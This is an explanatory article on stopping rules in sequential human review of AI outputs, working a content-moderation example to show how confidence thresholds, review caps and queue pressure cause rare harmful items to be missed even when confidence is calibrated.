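# Stopping rules in sequential human review of AI outputs, and their effect on rare cases

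## How review that stops at a confidence threshold works

In sequential human review, people judge the same AI output one after another until the organisation is confident enough in an answer. Content moderation is a typical setting. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, describe platforms that pass posts through keyword filters, classifiers, language models and human reviewers, with further rounds for ambiguous posts.

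An *item* is one AI output, or one case on which an AI has given an answer. A *review* is one person's judgment of one item. The *stopping rule* determines when to stop collecting reviews and accept an answer, and therefore how much human attention each item gets. If harmful items are rare, a little evidence is enough to accept an item as harmless, so some harmful items are accepted as harmless too.

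In an invented example used throughout, an AI labels posts "acceptable" or "harmful". One post in ten is harmful, so "harmful" is the *rare class*, with a *base rate* of 10%. Each reviewer who checks a label is right 80% of the time, for both harmful and acceptable posts. Review of a post ends when the probability of either answer reaches the *threshold* of 95%.

### One vote worked by hand

The calculation starts from a *prior*, the probability of an answer before anyone has reviewed the item. The prior can come from the base rate, the AI's own score for the item, or both. Here it is the base rate alone, so every post starts with a 10% probability of being harmful. Each review updates this probability to a *posterior*, also called the *confidence*.

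The arithmetic is easier in odds, the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its opposite. A probability of 10% is odds of 1/9, and the 95% threshold is odds of 19 to 1. The weight of a vote is its *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the vote is if the post is harmful than if it is acceptable. Reviewers vote "harmful" on 80% of harmful posts and 20% of acceptable ones, so a "harmful" vote has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. An "acceptable" vote has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Bayes' rule then says:

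odds after the vote = odds before the vote × likelihood ratio

If the first reviewer votes "harmful", the odds that the post is harmful rise from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 4/13, or 31%. Neither answer has reached 95%, so the post goes to another reviewer. If the first reviewer instead votes "acceptable", the odds fall from 1/9 to 1/36, a probability of 2.7%. Confidence in "acceptable" is then 97.3%, so review of the post ends.

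Counting posts gives the same result. Take 1,000 posts and one review of each:

| | Vote "harmful" | Vote "acceptable" | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable posts | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Of the 260 posts with a "harmful" vote, 80 (31%) are harmful, compared with 20 (2.7%) of the 740 with an "acceptable" vote.

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, the *log-odds*, because it turns multiplication into addition. Each vote adds or subtracts log 4, about 1.39. The log-odds of "harmful" start at −2.20, and review stops at +2.94 or −2.94. The starting point is therefore about 0.7 from the "acceptable" limit and 5.1 from the "harmful" limit. A single "acceptable" vote can close a post, while closing it as harmful takes four more "harmful" votes than "acceptable" ones. If the prior came from an AI score that put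 "acceptable" at 98%, the post would start beyond the limit and no person would see it.

Li and colleagues designed their version of this rule for a system that queries language models, but their analysis applies to any noisy source that chooses between two answers. They prove that with a 95% threshold, at most 5% of final answers are wrong. They assume that the prior is correct, that reviewers' accuracies are known, and that votes are independent given the true answer. Reviewers can be more accurate on one class than the other. If they caught 60% of harmful posts and passed 95% of acceptable ones, a "harmful" vote would multiply the odds that a post is harmful by 12, while an "acceptable" vote would multiply them by only 0.42, because these reviewers also pass 40% of harmful posts.

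### Errors, calibration and unusual items

The *miss rate* is the share of truly rare items that are labelled common, which here means the share of harmful posts that are closed as acceptable. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of truly common items that are labelled rare. Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answer is right, so that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

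A review process can be well calibrated and still have a high miss rate. Of the 740 posts that close after one "acceptable" vote, 720 are acceptable, which matches the calculated 97.3%. The other 20 are harmful, and they make up a fifth of all the harmful posts.

A rare item also differs from an *unusual* one, which is unlike most others and on which reviewers or the AI are less reliable. A crude threat belongs to the rare class, but anyone can recognise it. A satirical post that repeats a slur to mock it may be acceptable and still divide reviewers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction for machine learning models, between atypical classes and atypical inputs. They found that models were less accurate and more overconfident on both.

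In *How Many Workers to Ask?*, Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014) studied 250,000 answers to 2,700 questions on Microsoft's in-house crowdsourcing platform. Difficulty was spread almost evenly over a wide range, and the better workers were clearly more accurate than the rest only on the harder questions. Assuming that reviewers are right 80% of the time on every item hides these differences. If they are right only 55% of the time on some unusual post, a "harmful" vote should multiply the odds that the post is harmful by about 1.2, so a rule that multiplies them by 4 greatly overstates the evidence. The study probably understates the problem, because it took the majority answer as correct even when most workers were wrong.

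### Three ways to allocate reviews

The simplest design gives every item the same number of reviews. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, uses three annotations per item. The number can matter in close cases: in six comparisons, a model failed with three annotations and narrowly passed with ten. In the invented case, three reviews and a majority vote would mislabel 10.4% of posts in each class. The miss rate would be about half the rate the stopping rule has already reached after one vote. But 94 acceptable posts would be labelled harmful, alongside 90 that really are, and every post would need three reviews, including the obvious ones. Abraham and colleagues object to spending that many reviews on obvious items. They argue that one or two workers can confirm that facebook.com is a relevant result for the search "facebook",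 while an unfamiliar site about solar storms needs more.

Another design either accepts the AI's answer to an item or sends the item to one person, whose decision is final. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of combining people and language models in labelling, with reported cost reductions of 50% to 96%. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) study a version in which an auditor sees every output whose confidence score falls below a threshold, plus a few randomly chosen outputs above it. The method adjusts the threshold as errors are found, to keep the share of AI errors that escape audit below a chosen level. If the rare class is "wrong AI answers", that share is the miss rate. The method assumes that the auditor always corrects an error, so under that assumption a second review would add nothing.

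Repeated review with a stopping rule drops that assumption. After each answer, the item either gets a final result or goes to one more reviewer. In practice there is also a *review cap*, the maximum number of reviews per item. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, noted that sequential sampling could go on forever and that practitioners usually set an upper limit.

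Some items will reach the cap with neither answer at 95%. The organisation can pass them to a specialist or accept the more probable answer. Accepting the more probable answer gives up the 95% assurance for those items, and that answer can differ from the one most reviewers gave. With a cap of seven, a post might collect four "harmful" votes and three "acceptable" ones. Its probability of being harmful is then 31%, the same as after a single "harmful" vote, so it closes as acceptable.

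### Stopping on an item and stopping on a collection

When to stop reviewing one post is a separate question from when to stop reviewing a set of posts, but the literature uses much the same words for both.

When lawyers and medical researchers screen a collection of documents, software ranks the documents, people read down the list, and a stopping rule determines when they stop. Most of these rules aim for a target *recall*, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines as the share of all relevant documents that reviewers have found by the stopping point. The rules assume that the reviewers' verdicts are correct, at least on a random sample. They do not address how many people should read the same document.

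The phrase "confidence-based stopping" is especially easy to misread. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, use it for a rule that ends a literature search once the studies read so far are enough to answer a medical question, such as whether a diagnostic test detects more than 75% of cases. Across 135 test evaluations, their better rule left 74% of documents unread on that question and found only 41.5% of the relevant studies, yet it led to the same decision as the full evidence 92.6% of the time. Such a rule suits someone who wants one conclusion from many documents, but it would work poorly for a platform that needs to find every harmful post.

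Some collection rules concern a rate. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines AI judgments with selective human checks to decide whether the share of, say, policy-violating responses is at a low level or a high one. Sampling stops when the evidence about the share is strong enough. A company could therefore establish that very few of its responses break the rules without knowing which ones do. Conversely, 95% confidence on each closed post does not show what fraction of the harmful posts the review has caught.

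### Where the idea came from

The mathematics dates from the Second World War. Its forerunner was a factory inspection scheme by Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, in which an inspector drew a small sample from a lot of goods and took a second only if the first was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), the general theory began with a question from a captain in the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, who wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending anti-aircraft gunnery trials early. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, took the problem to their colleague Abraham Wald. Wallis recalled that Wald at first doubted such tests could match existing ones, then telephoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to build them (quoted in Conversable Economist,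 *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis*, 2020).

Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* in 1943 and published it in June 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or observes again. The test stops when the likelihood ratio of all observations so far crosses one of two limits. The rule in the invented case is the same test, with the prior built into the limits. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average.

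*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes accepting or rejecting a lot of articles as the most common application of sequential sampling. Each observation is one article, and the decision applies to the whole lot. Review of AI outputs uses the same arithmetic to judge a single item, with people's votes as the observations. However, articles drawn at random from a large lot are close to independent, while people who read the same misleading post may well make the same mistake.

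Stopping rules are attractive today because there is so much material to review. Gibbs and colleagues state that experts cannot review every decision an AI agent makes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity. It gives the example of scientific publishing, where about one in twenty papers accepted at two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two probably invented references that had passed peer review. The paper proposes limiting how much material comes in, whereas a stopping rule leaves the inflow unchanged and uses fewer reviews on items that look easy.

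### Where bias against rare items can enter

The stopping rule itself causes part of the bias. In the invented case, the prior is correct and the reviewers are exactly as accurate as the calculation assumes, but a mistaken first vote still permanently ends review of a harmful post, while a mistaken first vote on an acceptable post only sends it to another reviewer.

Both the AI's score and the reviewers' votes can introduce errors. An overconfident score moves the prior too far towards the common answer and can close an unusual item before anyone has looked at it. Reviewers who see the AI's label may also lean towards it. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites recent evidence of this effect, called anchoring. If the AI's score has already set the prior, a vote influenced by the AI's label makes the rule count some of the same evidence twice.

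Even a well-run review can produce misleading figures. Lewis and colleagues give an example in which a team stops reading once it has found half of a random sample of relevant documents. With ten documents in the sample, the team will on average have found only about 45% of the relevant documents in a large collection, because it checks the estimate repeatedly and stops the first time it is high enough. The posterior remains reliable under early stopping if its inputs are right, because the 5% error limit already allows for it. Statistics computed from the review records don't account for early stopping. Each of the 740 posts that closed after one "acceptable" vote has only one review on file, so the records show no disagreement about the 20 harmful posts among them.

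## How the threshold sets the number of reviews each output receives

In the invented case, each vote moves the log-odds of "harmful" up or down by 1.39, and review ends when they reach +2.94 or −2.94. The log-odds follow a *random walk*. The expected number of reviews can be calculated from the distance to the limits and the average net change in log-odds per vote.

### Distance divided by speed

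Suppose first that a post starts at even odds. One vote raises the confidence to 80%. A two-vote lead raises it to 16/17, or 94.1%, just short of the threshold, and a three-vote lead raises it to 64/65, or 98.5%. The post therefore closes when one answer leads by three votes, however many votes that takes.

Reviewers vote for the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time, so an average review moves the lead 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 votes towards the truth. In log-odds that is 0.6 × 1.39 = 0.83, the average evidence per review. Since each review adds the same amount on average, the expected distance travelled by the end is the expected number of reviews times 0.83. This is Wald's identity, and turning it round gives

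expected reviews = expected distance travelled ÷ average evidence per review

The expected distance is a little under three votes because some posts end at the wrong limit. The odds at closing are 64 to 1, so 64 posts in 65 end three votes in the right direction and one ends three votes in the wrong direction. The average is 3 × 63/65 = 2.91 votes, or 4.03 in log-odds. Dividing 4.03 by the evidence per review gives an average of 4.8 reviews per post.

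Votes come in whole numbers, so a small change to the threshold can have no effect or a large one. With even starting odds, thresholds of 95% and 98% produce the same rule, since both require a lead of three votes. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 94% reduces the required lead to two votes and the expected number of reviews from 4.8 to 2.9.

Less accurate reviewers need many more reviews to reach the threshold, because each review adds less evidence and reviews contradict each other more often. At 60% accuracy the average evidence per review is 0.08, a tenth of the figure at 80%. *Filtering With the Crowd* (Groz, Levin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which people say whether a cereal contains gluten and are wrong 40% of the time. Half of all cereals contain gluten, and the final decision must be right 90% of the time. The paper's rule stops when one side leads by six answers,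 or takes a majority vote if neither side has that lead after 51. It needs about 23 answers on average, while the formula gives 25 without the limit of 51. A plain majority vote with a limit of 41 answers needs about 34, even if it stops as soon as one side has 21.

### How the AI's score moves the starting point

For a post with a 10% chance of being harmful, one "acceptable" vote closes the review, while closing it as harmful takes a lead of four "harmful" votes, which raises the probability to 96.6%. The expected distance depends on the share of posts that end at each limit, which can be calculated from the likelihood ratios. At the "harmful" limit, the votes have multiplied the odds by 4⁴ = 256, so a harmful post is 256 times as likely as an acceptable one to end there. At the "acceptable" limit, the votes have divided the odds by four, so a harmful post is a quarter as likely to end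 there. Both conditions hold only if 75.1% of harmful posts and 0.3% of acceptable posts close as harmful.

For a harmful post, the expected distance is 0.751 × 4 − 0.249 × 1 = 2.75 votes towards "harmful". Dividing by 0.6 gives an average of 4.6 reviews. For an acceptable post, the count moves an average of 0.985 votes towards "acceptable", which takes 1.6 reviews. If one post in ten is harmful, the overall average is 1.9 reviews per post.

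The number of reviews varies widely around these averages. A fifth of harmful posts close after a single mistaken vote, and the rest receive 5.5 reviews on average. Harmful posts make up 10% of the stream and receive 24% of the reviews, so the rule does direct extra attention to the rare class, but only to posts whose first reviewer was right.

If the AI gives each post its own score, the starting point varies by post. The table shows the same calculation for several scores, assuming each score is correct.

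| AI's probability of "harmful" | Lead that closes as acceptable | Lead that closes as harmful | Reviews, acceptable post | Reviews, harmful post | Reviews, average post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 2 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 6% | 1 | 5 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 4% | 0 | not applicable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

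One "acceptable" vote is enough to close any post that the AI scores between 5% and 17%. Above 17%, one such vote is not enough, so a single reviewer cannot end the review by mistakenly voting "acceptable".

A stopping rule should give more reviews to posts on which reviewers disagree, which is part of its appeal. It does so when it starts from a 50% probability that a post is harmful. If reviewers are right only 55% of the time on an unusual post, and the rule still assumes 80%, the expected number of reviews rises from 4.8 to 8.8. When the rule starts from a 10% probability, an unusual acceptable post also gets more reviews, on average 3.6 instead of 1.6. But an unusual harmful post gets 4.4, slightly fewer than the 4.6 for an ordinary harmful post, because the first vote is more likely to close it before any disagreement can appear.

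### Items that close with no human review

With a 95% threshold, a post closes without human review if its score is 5% or less, or 95% or more. A post scored at 4%, for example, closes because the AI is already 96% confident that it is "acceptable". The expected number of reviews drops from 1.9 at a score of 6% to zero at 5%. If the scores are right, 40 of every 1,000 posts scored at 4% are harmful, and no reviewer sees them. Because nobody votes on these posts, there is also no way to tell from votes whether their scores are too low.

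The effect is more severe if the prior is the base rate alone. If 1% of posts are harmful, every post starts at 99% confidence in "acceptable", so with a 95% threshold they are all marked acceptable without review. The rule meets its accuracy target, since only 1% of the answers are wrong, but it finds no harmful posts. Li and colleagues note that their rule makes no queries when the prior already meets the requirement, and they limit their analysis to cases where each answer's prior probability exceeds the permitted error. Rare classes often don't meet that condition.

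How much work this zero-review region saves depends on the AI's scores. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured the saving on six document-heavy workflows from financial services, run with four families of models and three tool set-ups. When the tool stated no confidence, people had to review 100% of its output because they had no indication of where to look. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence, the share they had to review fell to 49%. With this lighter review, the remaining errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations and exceeded it in the other three.

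### When a cap puts the threshold out of reach

A cap on reviews can make one of the two answers impossible to reach. If a post starts with a 10% probability of being harmful, closing it as harmful takes at least four reviews. With a cap of three, even three "harmful" votes raise the probability only to 88%, which is below the threshold. The table covers 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful.

| Votes received | Harmful posts | Acceptable posts | Probability of "harmful" | Status |
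|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "acceptable" | 20 | 720 | 2.7% | Closed as acceptable |
| One "harmful", then two "acceptable" | 3 | 115 | 2.7% | Closed as acceptable |
| Two "harmful" and one "acceptable", in an order that keeps the post open | 26 | 58 | 31% | Undecided at the cap |
| Three "harmful" | 51 | 7 | 88% | Undecided at the cap |

The cap reduces the average from 1.9 reviews per post to 1.5 and leaves 142 posts undecided, 77 of them harmful. The default rule, which is what the organisation does with posts that reach the cap, determines what happens to those 77. If the organisation removes posts only at 95% confidence and leaves the rest up, all 100 harmful posts stay up. If it accepts the more probable answer, it removes the 51 harmful posts with three "harmful" votes and leaves up the other 49. If it sends undecided posts to a specialist, the specialist sees all 77, but one post in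 seven needs a further, more expensive review.

The cap also pushes the overall error rate above the 5% maximum that the threshold was supposed to guarantee. Accepting the more probable answer produces 49 misses and 7 false alarms, an error rate of 5.6%. Groz and colleagues found the same effect in a worked case with a cap of 15 answers and a permitted error of 0.75%, where the capped rule had an error rate of 0.8%. To compensate, they moved both limits outwards by almost one answer, which reduced the error rate to 0.74% and raised the average number of answers from 6.9 to 7.7.

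Whether an item can reach the threshold within a cap on reviews depends on the AI's initial estimate. In the invented case, three reviews can close a post as harmful only if the AI already gives it at least a 23% chance of being harmful. In *CrowdScreen*, Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues represent a stopping rule as a grid, with "no" votes along one side and "yes" votes along the other, and mark each point as pass, fail or ask again. There may be no grid that satisfies both a cap on reviews and an error limit at every stopping point. They therefore concentrate on a looser requirement, an error limit averaged over all items. A shopping site might accept a doubtful decision on the occasional photograph with ten votes each way, since such photographs hardly affect the average. They suggest that a limit at every stopping point may be preferable where an error is disastrous, as in checking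 patients for a disease.

Ham and colleagues face a similar limit when they test a claim about a whole collection, because they choose and pay for a fixed pool of items in advance. They specify before the test begins how to decide if the pool runs out, so both error rates stay within their limits. An organisation that reviews single items could likewise fix its default rule in advance and account for it when calculating the error rate.

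### Stricter thresholds and better-matched reviewers

Raising the threshold adds fewer reviews than one might expect from the percentages. If the permitted error is α, the limits lie at log((1 − α)/α), which is close to log(1/α) when α is small. Cutting the permitted error tenfold moves each limit outwards by log 10, or 2.3, which takes about 2.8 more reviews at 0.83 per review. The next tenfold cut adds the same number again. In the invented case with a 10% start, the average rises from 1.9 reviews at a 95% threshold to 3.8 at 99% and 7.2 at 99.9%.

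Li and colleagues prove that the expected number of queries must grow as α shrinks, no matter which sources are used. Each source contributes its expected number of queries times the evidence per query, and the total must reach roughly log(1/α) whichever answer is true. A skewed prior raises the evidence required for one answer by a fixed amount and lowers it for the other by the same amount, but it does not change the rate of growth.

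The result depends on the assumption that each further vote brings new evidence, with errors at the known rate. Groz and colleagues found limits to this assumption with a pool of 100 workers. When they required very high accuracy, extra workers did not always help with the most difficult items. One question was whether a dish contained eggs. About a fifth of the dishes did, and workers missed the eggs 57% of the time. A rule based on the assumption that reviewers are usually right would move these dishes towards the wrong limit, and more reviews would only increase the confidence placed in the wrong answer.

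The lenient reviewers described earlier, who flag 60% of harmful posts and pass 95% of acceptable ones, give strong evidence when they vote "harmful". A strict reviewer who flags 95% of harmful posts but passes only 60% of acceptable ones would give equally strong evidence when voting "acceptable". On an acceptable post, the strict reviewer supplies an average of 1.14 units of evidence per vote and the lenient one 0.70. The figures are reversed on a harmful post.

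Li and colleagues build their method on this difference. For each answer, the method selects one source that confirms it efficiently, given price and delay. It then always asks the source that matches the currently more probable answer, so a post with a 10% chance of being harmful would go to the strict reviewer first. As the permitted error approaches zero, the cost of this two-source policy approaches that of the best possible policy, however many other sources are available. At a fixed error limit, the best policy can be more complicated, and Li and colleagues construct cases in which it almost always consults every source. In another example, each of two sources supplies five times as much evidence when one answer is true as when the other is. Using the better source alone then costs three times as much as using both if the cost of delay is proportional to waiting time, and thirteen times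 as much if it is proportional to the square of waiting time.

Li and colleagues tested the method with 18 language models that judged solutions to university mathematics problems. They measured each model's accuracy, cost and speed, then simulated the two-model policy. At strict thresholds, it generally cost only a few percent more than a benchmark that could use all 18. The simulation drew correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, so it gives no direct evidence about a rare class. Human reviewers also tire and see each other's decisions, which the method does not account for.

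According to the same theory, when each answer is only slightly better than a guess and the permitted error is very small, a plan that fixes the number of queries in advance needs four times as many as the best sequential policy. The fixed plan has to give every item as many queries as the unluckiest items need. The gap is smaller with more accurate reviewers. In the invented case with an even start, a fixed panel would need 11 votes to match the 98.5% accuracy that the stopping rule reaches with an average of 4.8.

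### What a further review is worth

Nothing so far justifies 95% over any other number. That depends on what an error costs and what a review costs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a simple condition for a single value read from a document. Let *q* be the probability that the current answer is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the probability that the answer is still wrong after review. Accepting the answer now has an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*L*. Reviewing it has an expected loss of *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore the better choice only if

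*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose the AI rates a post 96% likely to be acceptable, and a specialist leaves 1% of answers wrong. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 1 − 0.01 − 0.05 = 94%, and the organisation should accept the post without review. If an error costs as much as 500 reviews, the threshold is 98.8%, and the post should go to the specialist. Because the threshold depends on the cost of an error, an organisation that loses more from missing a harmful post than from wrongly removing an acceptable one needs different thresholds for the answers "acceptable" and "harmful".

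Sometimes review is not worthwhile at any level of confidence. If reviewers leave 20% of answers wrong and an error costs only 1.25 times as much as a review, the confidence below which review is worthwhile falls to zero.

Where several people may review the same item, the condition can mislead if it is applied to one vote at a time. If a post has a 10% chance of being "harmful", one ordinary vote cannot change the answer, because even a "harmful" vote raises the probability only to 31%. The expected error is 10% with or without the vote, so the vote alone does not meet the condition. But a "harmful" vote would justify asking for more votes, and those could change the answer. The right comparison is therefore between stopping now and the whole course of review that might follow. Here, review to the 95% threshold reduces the overall error from 10% to 2.8% and takes 1.9 reviews on average.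 This is better than accepting every post unseen if avoiding one error is worth more than about 27 reviews.

Lonkar's result is theoretical and includes no data, so an organisation has to estimate the three quantities itself. He also requires that the share of documents sent for review not exceed what the reviewers can handle. If no threshold satisfies both this constraint and the error limits, the organisation may not accept any documents automatically under his framework. It also may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

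### What happens when reviewers are busy

The cost of a review is not fixed either. When other items are waiting, time spent on one of them delays all the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI drafts from a queue. A reviewer glances at a draft, estimates the probability π that it contains an error, and decides how long to spend on it. An escaped error costs *K*, an hour of the reviewer's time costs θ, and checking for *t* hours reduces the remaining risk to πe^(−κ*t*), where κ measures the reviewer's skill. The reviewer should continue until the next moment of checking costs more than the risk it removes. That gives

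checking time = (1/κ) × log(κ*K*π/θ), or zero if π is below θ/(κ*K*)

Drafts with a low enough starting risk again get no review, and for the rest, effort again grows with the logarithm of the starting risk. Every reviewed draft has the same remaining risk, θ/(κ*K*), whatever its risk at the start.

In the model, the threshold θ depends on the length of the queue, and checking lengthens the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the threshold and queue length that are consistent with each other. In their worked example, the threshold is 10.6%, and a draft with a 20% risk gets about 0.3 hours of checking. They then make risky drafts more common while new work arrives at the same rate. The extra checking and rework lengthen the queue, the cost of time triples and the threshold rises to 32.9%, so a draft with a 20% risk gets no check. Scrutiny falls when more of the drafts contain errors, even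 though every reviewer in the model behaves rationally.

The size of the change depends on parameters chosen for illustration. The model also treats all reviewers as one team, and assumes that all escaped errors are equally harmful on average and that nobody tries to exploit the threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that in content moderation or fraud detection, people who learn which cases get little review can tailor theirs to fall just below the threshold. They suggest making some checks random.

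*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) analyses a version closer to repeated review, in which a service runs one imperfect test after another on each customer while others wait. The best policy is to keep testing while the probability lies between two limits. Under certain conditions, these limits move closer together as the queue grows and as the customer has more tests. If the queue is long enough, the best decision can be to give the diagnosis that the test results point against. Applied to review of AI outputs, this would mean that a post could close during a busy period with the same votes that would leave it open during a quiet one.

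People do not adjust this well in practice. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory test of such rules.

The participants in this 2022 experiment stopped testing too early when the queue was short and more tests would have added little congestion, and too late when it was long. Their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than under the best policy. A threshold written into software avoids the first mistake but makes the second one worse, because it requires the same 1.9 reviews per post however many posts are waiting. If reviewers have time for only one review per post, the backlog grows until someone lowers the threshold or imposes a cap.

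## Why rare items are missed even when the confidence is correct

A 95% threshold limits the share of wrong answers among all closed posts, but not among the harmful ones. The rule can miss nearly half of the harmful posts even if the prior is right, the reviewers are exactly as accurate as assumed, and none of them leans towards the common answer.

### Confidence has no expected drift

In the invented case, the first vote raises the probability of "harmful" from 10% to 30.8% for 26% of posts and lowers it to 2.7% for the other 74%. The average after the vote is

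0.26 × 30.8% + 0.74 × 2.7% = 10%

which is where it began. The same holds for every later vote. If one could expect the next vote to raise a correct probability, that probability should already have been higher. Mathematicians call a quantity with no expected drift a *martingale*.

Choosing when to stop does not change the average either, so the probability at closing still averages 10% across all posts. This follows from the optional stopping theorem, which covers any rule that relies only on votes already cast, provided that review of every post eventually ends. For the same reason, a gambler with limited funds cannot gain on average from a fair game by choosing when to quit.

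Let *p* be the base rate, *U* the probability of "rare" at which an item closes as rare, and *L* the probability at which it closes as common. Suppose that every item closes exactly at one of these limits, with no jump past it. If a share *q* of items closes as rare, the average at closing is *qU* + (1 − *q*)*L*. This must equal *p*, so

*q* = (*p* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*)

Of the items that close as rare, a share *U* really are rare. Correctly labelled rare items therefore make up *qU* of all items, and dividing by the base rate gives

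share of rare items found = *U*(*p* − *L*)/[*p*(*U* − *L*)]

The miss rate is the remainder, *L*(*U* − *p*)/[*p*(*U* − *L*)].

With *U* = 0.95, *L* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.10, the rule finds 52.8% of harmful posts and misses 47.2%. Its false-alarm rate is 0.3%, and its overall error rate is exactly 5%, as intended. Out of 1,000 posts, the rule closes 944 as acceptable, of which 47 are harmful, and 56 as harmful, of which 3 are acceptable. Both groups contain 5% errors, but the acceptable group is so much larger that its errors include almost half of the 100 harmful posts.

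Reviewer accuracy does not appear in the formula. Posts reach the limits sooner with more accurate reviewers, but the rule still misses the same 47% as long as posts stop exactly at the limits.

The final labels also understate the base rate, since only 5.6% of posts end up labelled harmful. If the organisation used that figure as the prior for the next batch, the rule would find only about a tenth of the harmful posts.

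### The same rule in whole votes

Real votes move the probability in jumps, and a post closes at a lead of one "acceptable" vote or four "harmful" ones. This is the *gambler's ruin* problem, in which a player wins or loses one coin per round until he reaches a target or runs out. As calculated earlier, 75.1% of harmful posts and 0.29% of acceptable ones close as harmful. The miss rate is therefore 24.9%, and the overall error rate is 2.8%.

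The miss rate is about half that of the exact version because whole votes overshoot the limits, so each post closes with somewhat more evidence than the threshold requires, and the extra evidence prevents some misses. A single "acceptable" vote takes the probability from 10% to 2.7%, well past the 5% limit, and a lead of four "harmful" votes takes it to 96.6%. With these two closing values as *L* and *U*, the formula gives exactly 24.9%.

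The overshoot shrinks when each vote provides less evidence. If reviewers are right 60% of the time and the rule accounts for this, a post closes as acceptable at a lead of two votes and as harmful at a lead of thirteen. The miss rate is then 44.3%, and the average post needs 12 reviews instead of 1.9. The table shows both versions of the 95% rule for several starting probabilities. Both versions assume that the starting probability is correct, and the whole-vote version also assumes that reviewers are 80% accurate.

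| Starting probability of "harmful" | Miss rate, exact limits | False-alarm rate, exact limits | Miss rate, whole votes | False-alarm rate, whole votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 12.0% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 1.0% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 47.2% | 0.3% | 24.9% | 0.3% |
| 6% | 82.4% | 0.06% | 25.0% | 0.07% |
| 5% or less | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

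With exact limits, the miss rate rises smoothly to 100% as the starting probability falls to 5%. With whole votes, it changes in steps. It stays near 25% for every starting probability at which one "acceptable" vote closes a post, then jumps to 100% when the starting probability is low enough that posts close before anyone reviews them.

Li and colleagues prove a ceiling on both error rates that holds for votes of any strength and any mixture of reviewers. In the invented case, counting gives the same ceiling. When a post closes as acceptable, the odds that it is harmful are at most 1 to 19. There are only 900 acceptable posts, so at most 900/19 = 47.4 harmful posts can close as acceptable. Likewise, there are only 100 harmful posts, so at most 100/19 = 5.3 acceptable posts can close as harmful. The miss rate can therefore reach 47.4%, while the false-alarm rate cannot exceed 0.6%.

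Li and colleagues mainly study the case where the permitted error approaches zero, and the upper bounds on misses and false alarms then approach zero too. But at a fixed threshold of 95%, the upper bound on misses is 81 times the upper bound on false alarms, because every post starts much closer to the "acceptable" threshold than to the other one.

### Right on average, wrong for a given class

A rule can fail one class badly even when its confidence is correct. In a closely related debate, statisticians have argued about whether a researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look convincing can still trust a Bayesian posterior.

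Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof that the posterior stays calibrated under any stopping rule. They group all the vote sequences that end at the same odds. For example, a post can reach a 2.7% probability of being harmful through one "acceptable" vote, or through one "harmful" vote followed by two "acceptable" ones. Out of 1,000 posts, 20 harmful and 720 acceptable ones get the first sequence, and 3.2 harmful and 115.2 acceptable ones get the second. The ratio of harmful to acceptable posts is 1 to 36 for both sequences, and therefore for any mixture of them. The stopping rule affects how many posts get each sequence, but not this ratio.

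Hendriksen and colleagues distinguish calibration from two other claims that people make when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. The first is that the posterior depends only on the data and not on the rule that ended the collection. The second is that if a fixed hypothesis is true, the chance of ever rejecting it stays below a set limit, however often the researcher checks the data. A limit on the miss rate would be a guarantee of the second kind, with "this post is harmful" as the hypothesis, and calibration does not provide it.

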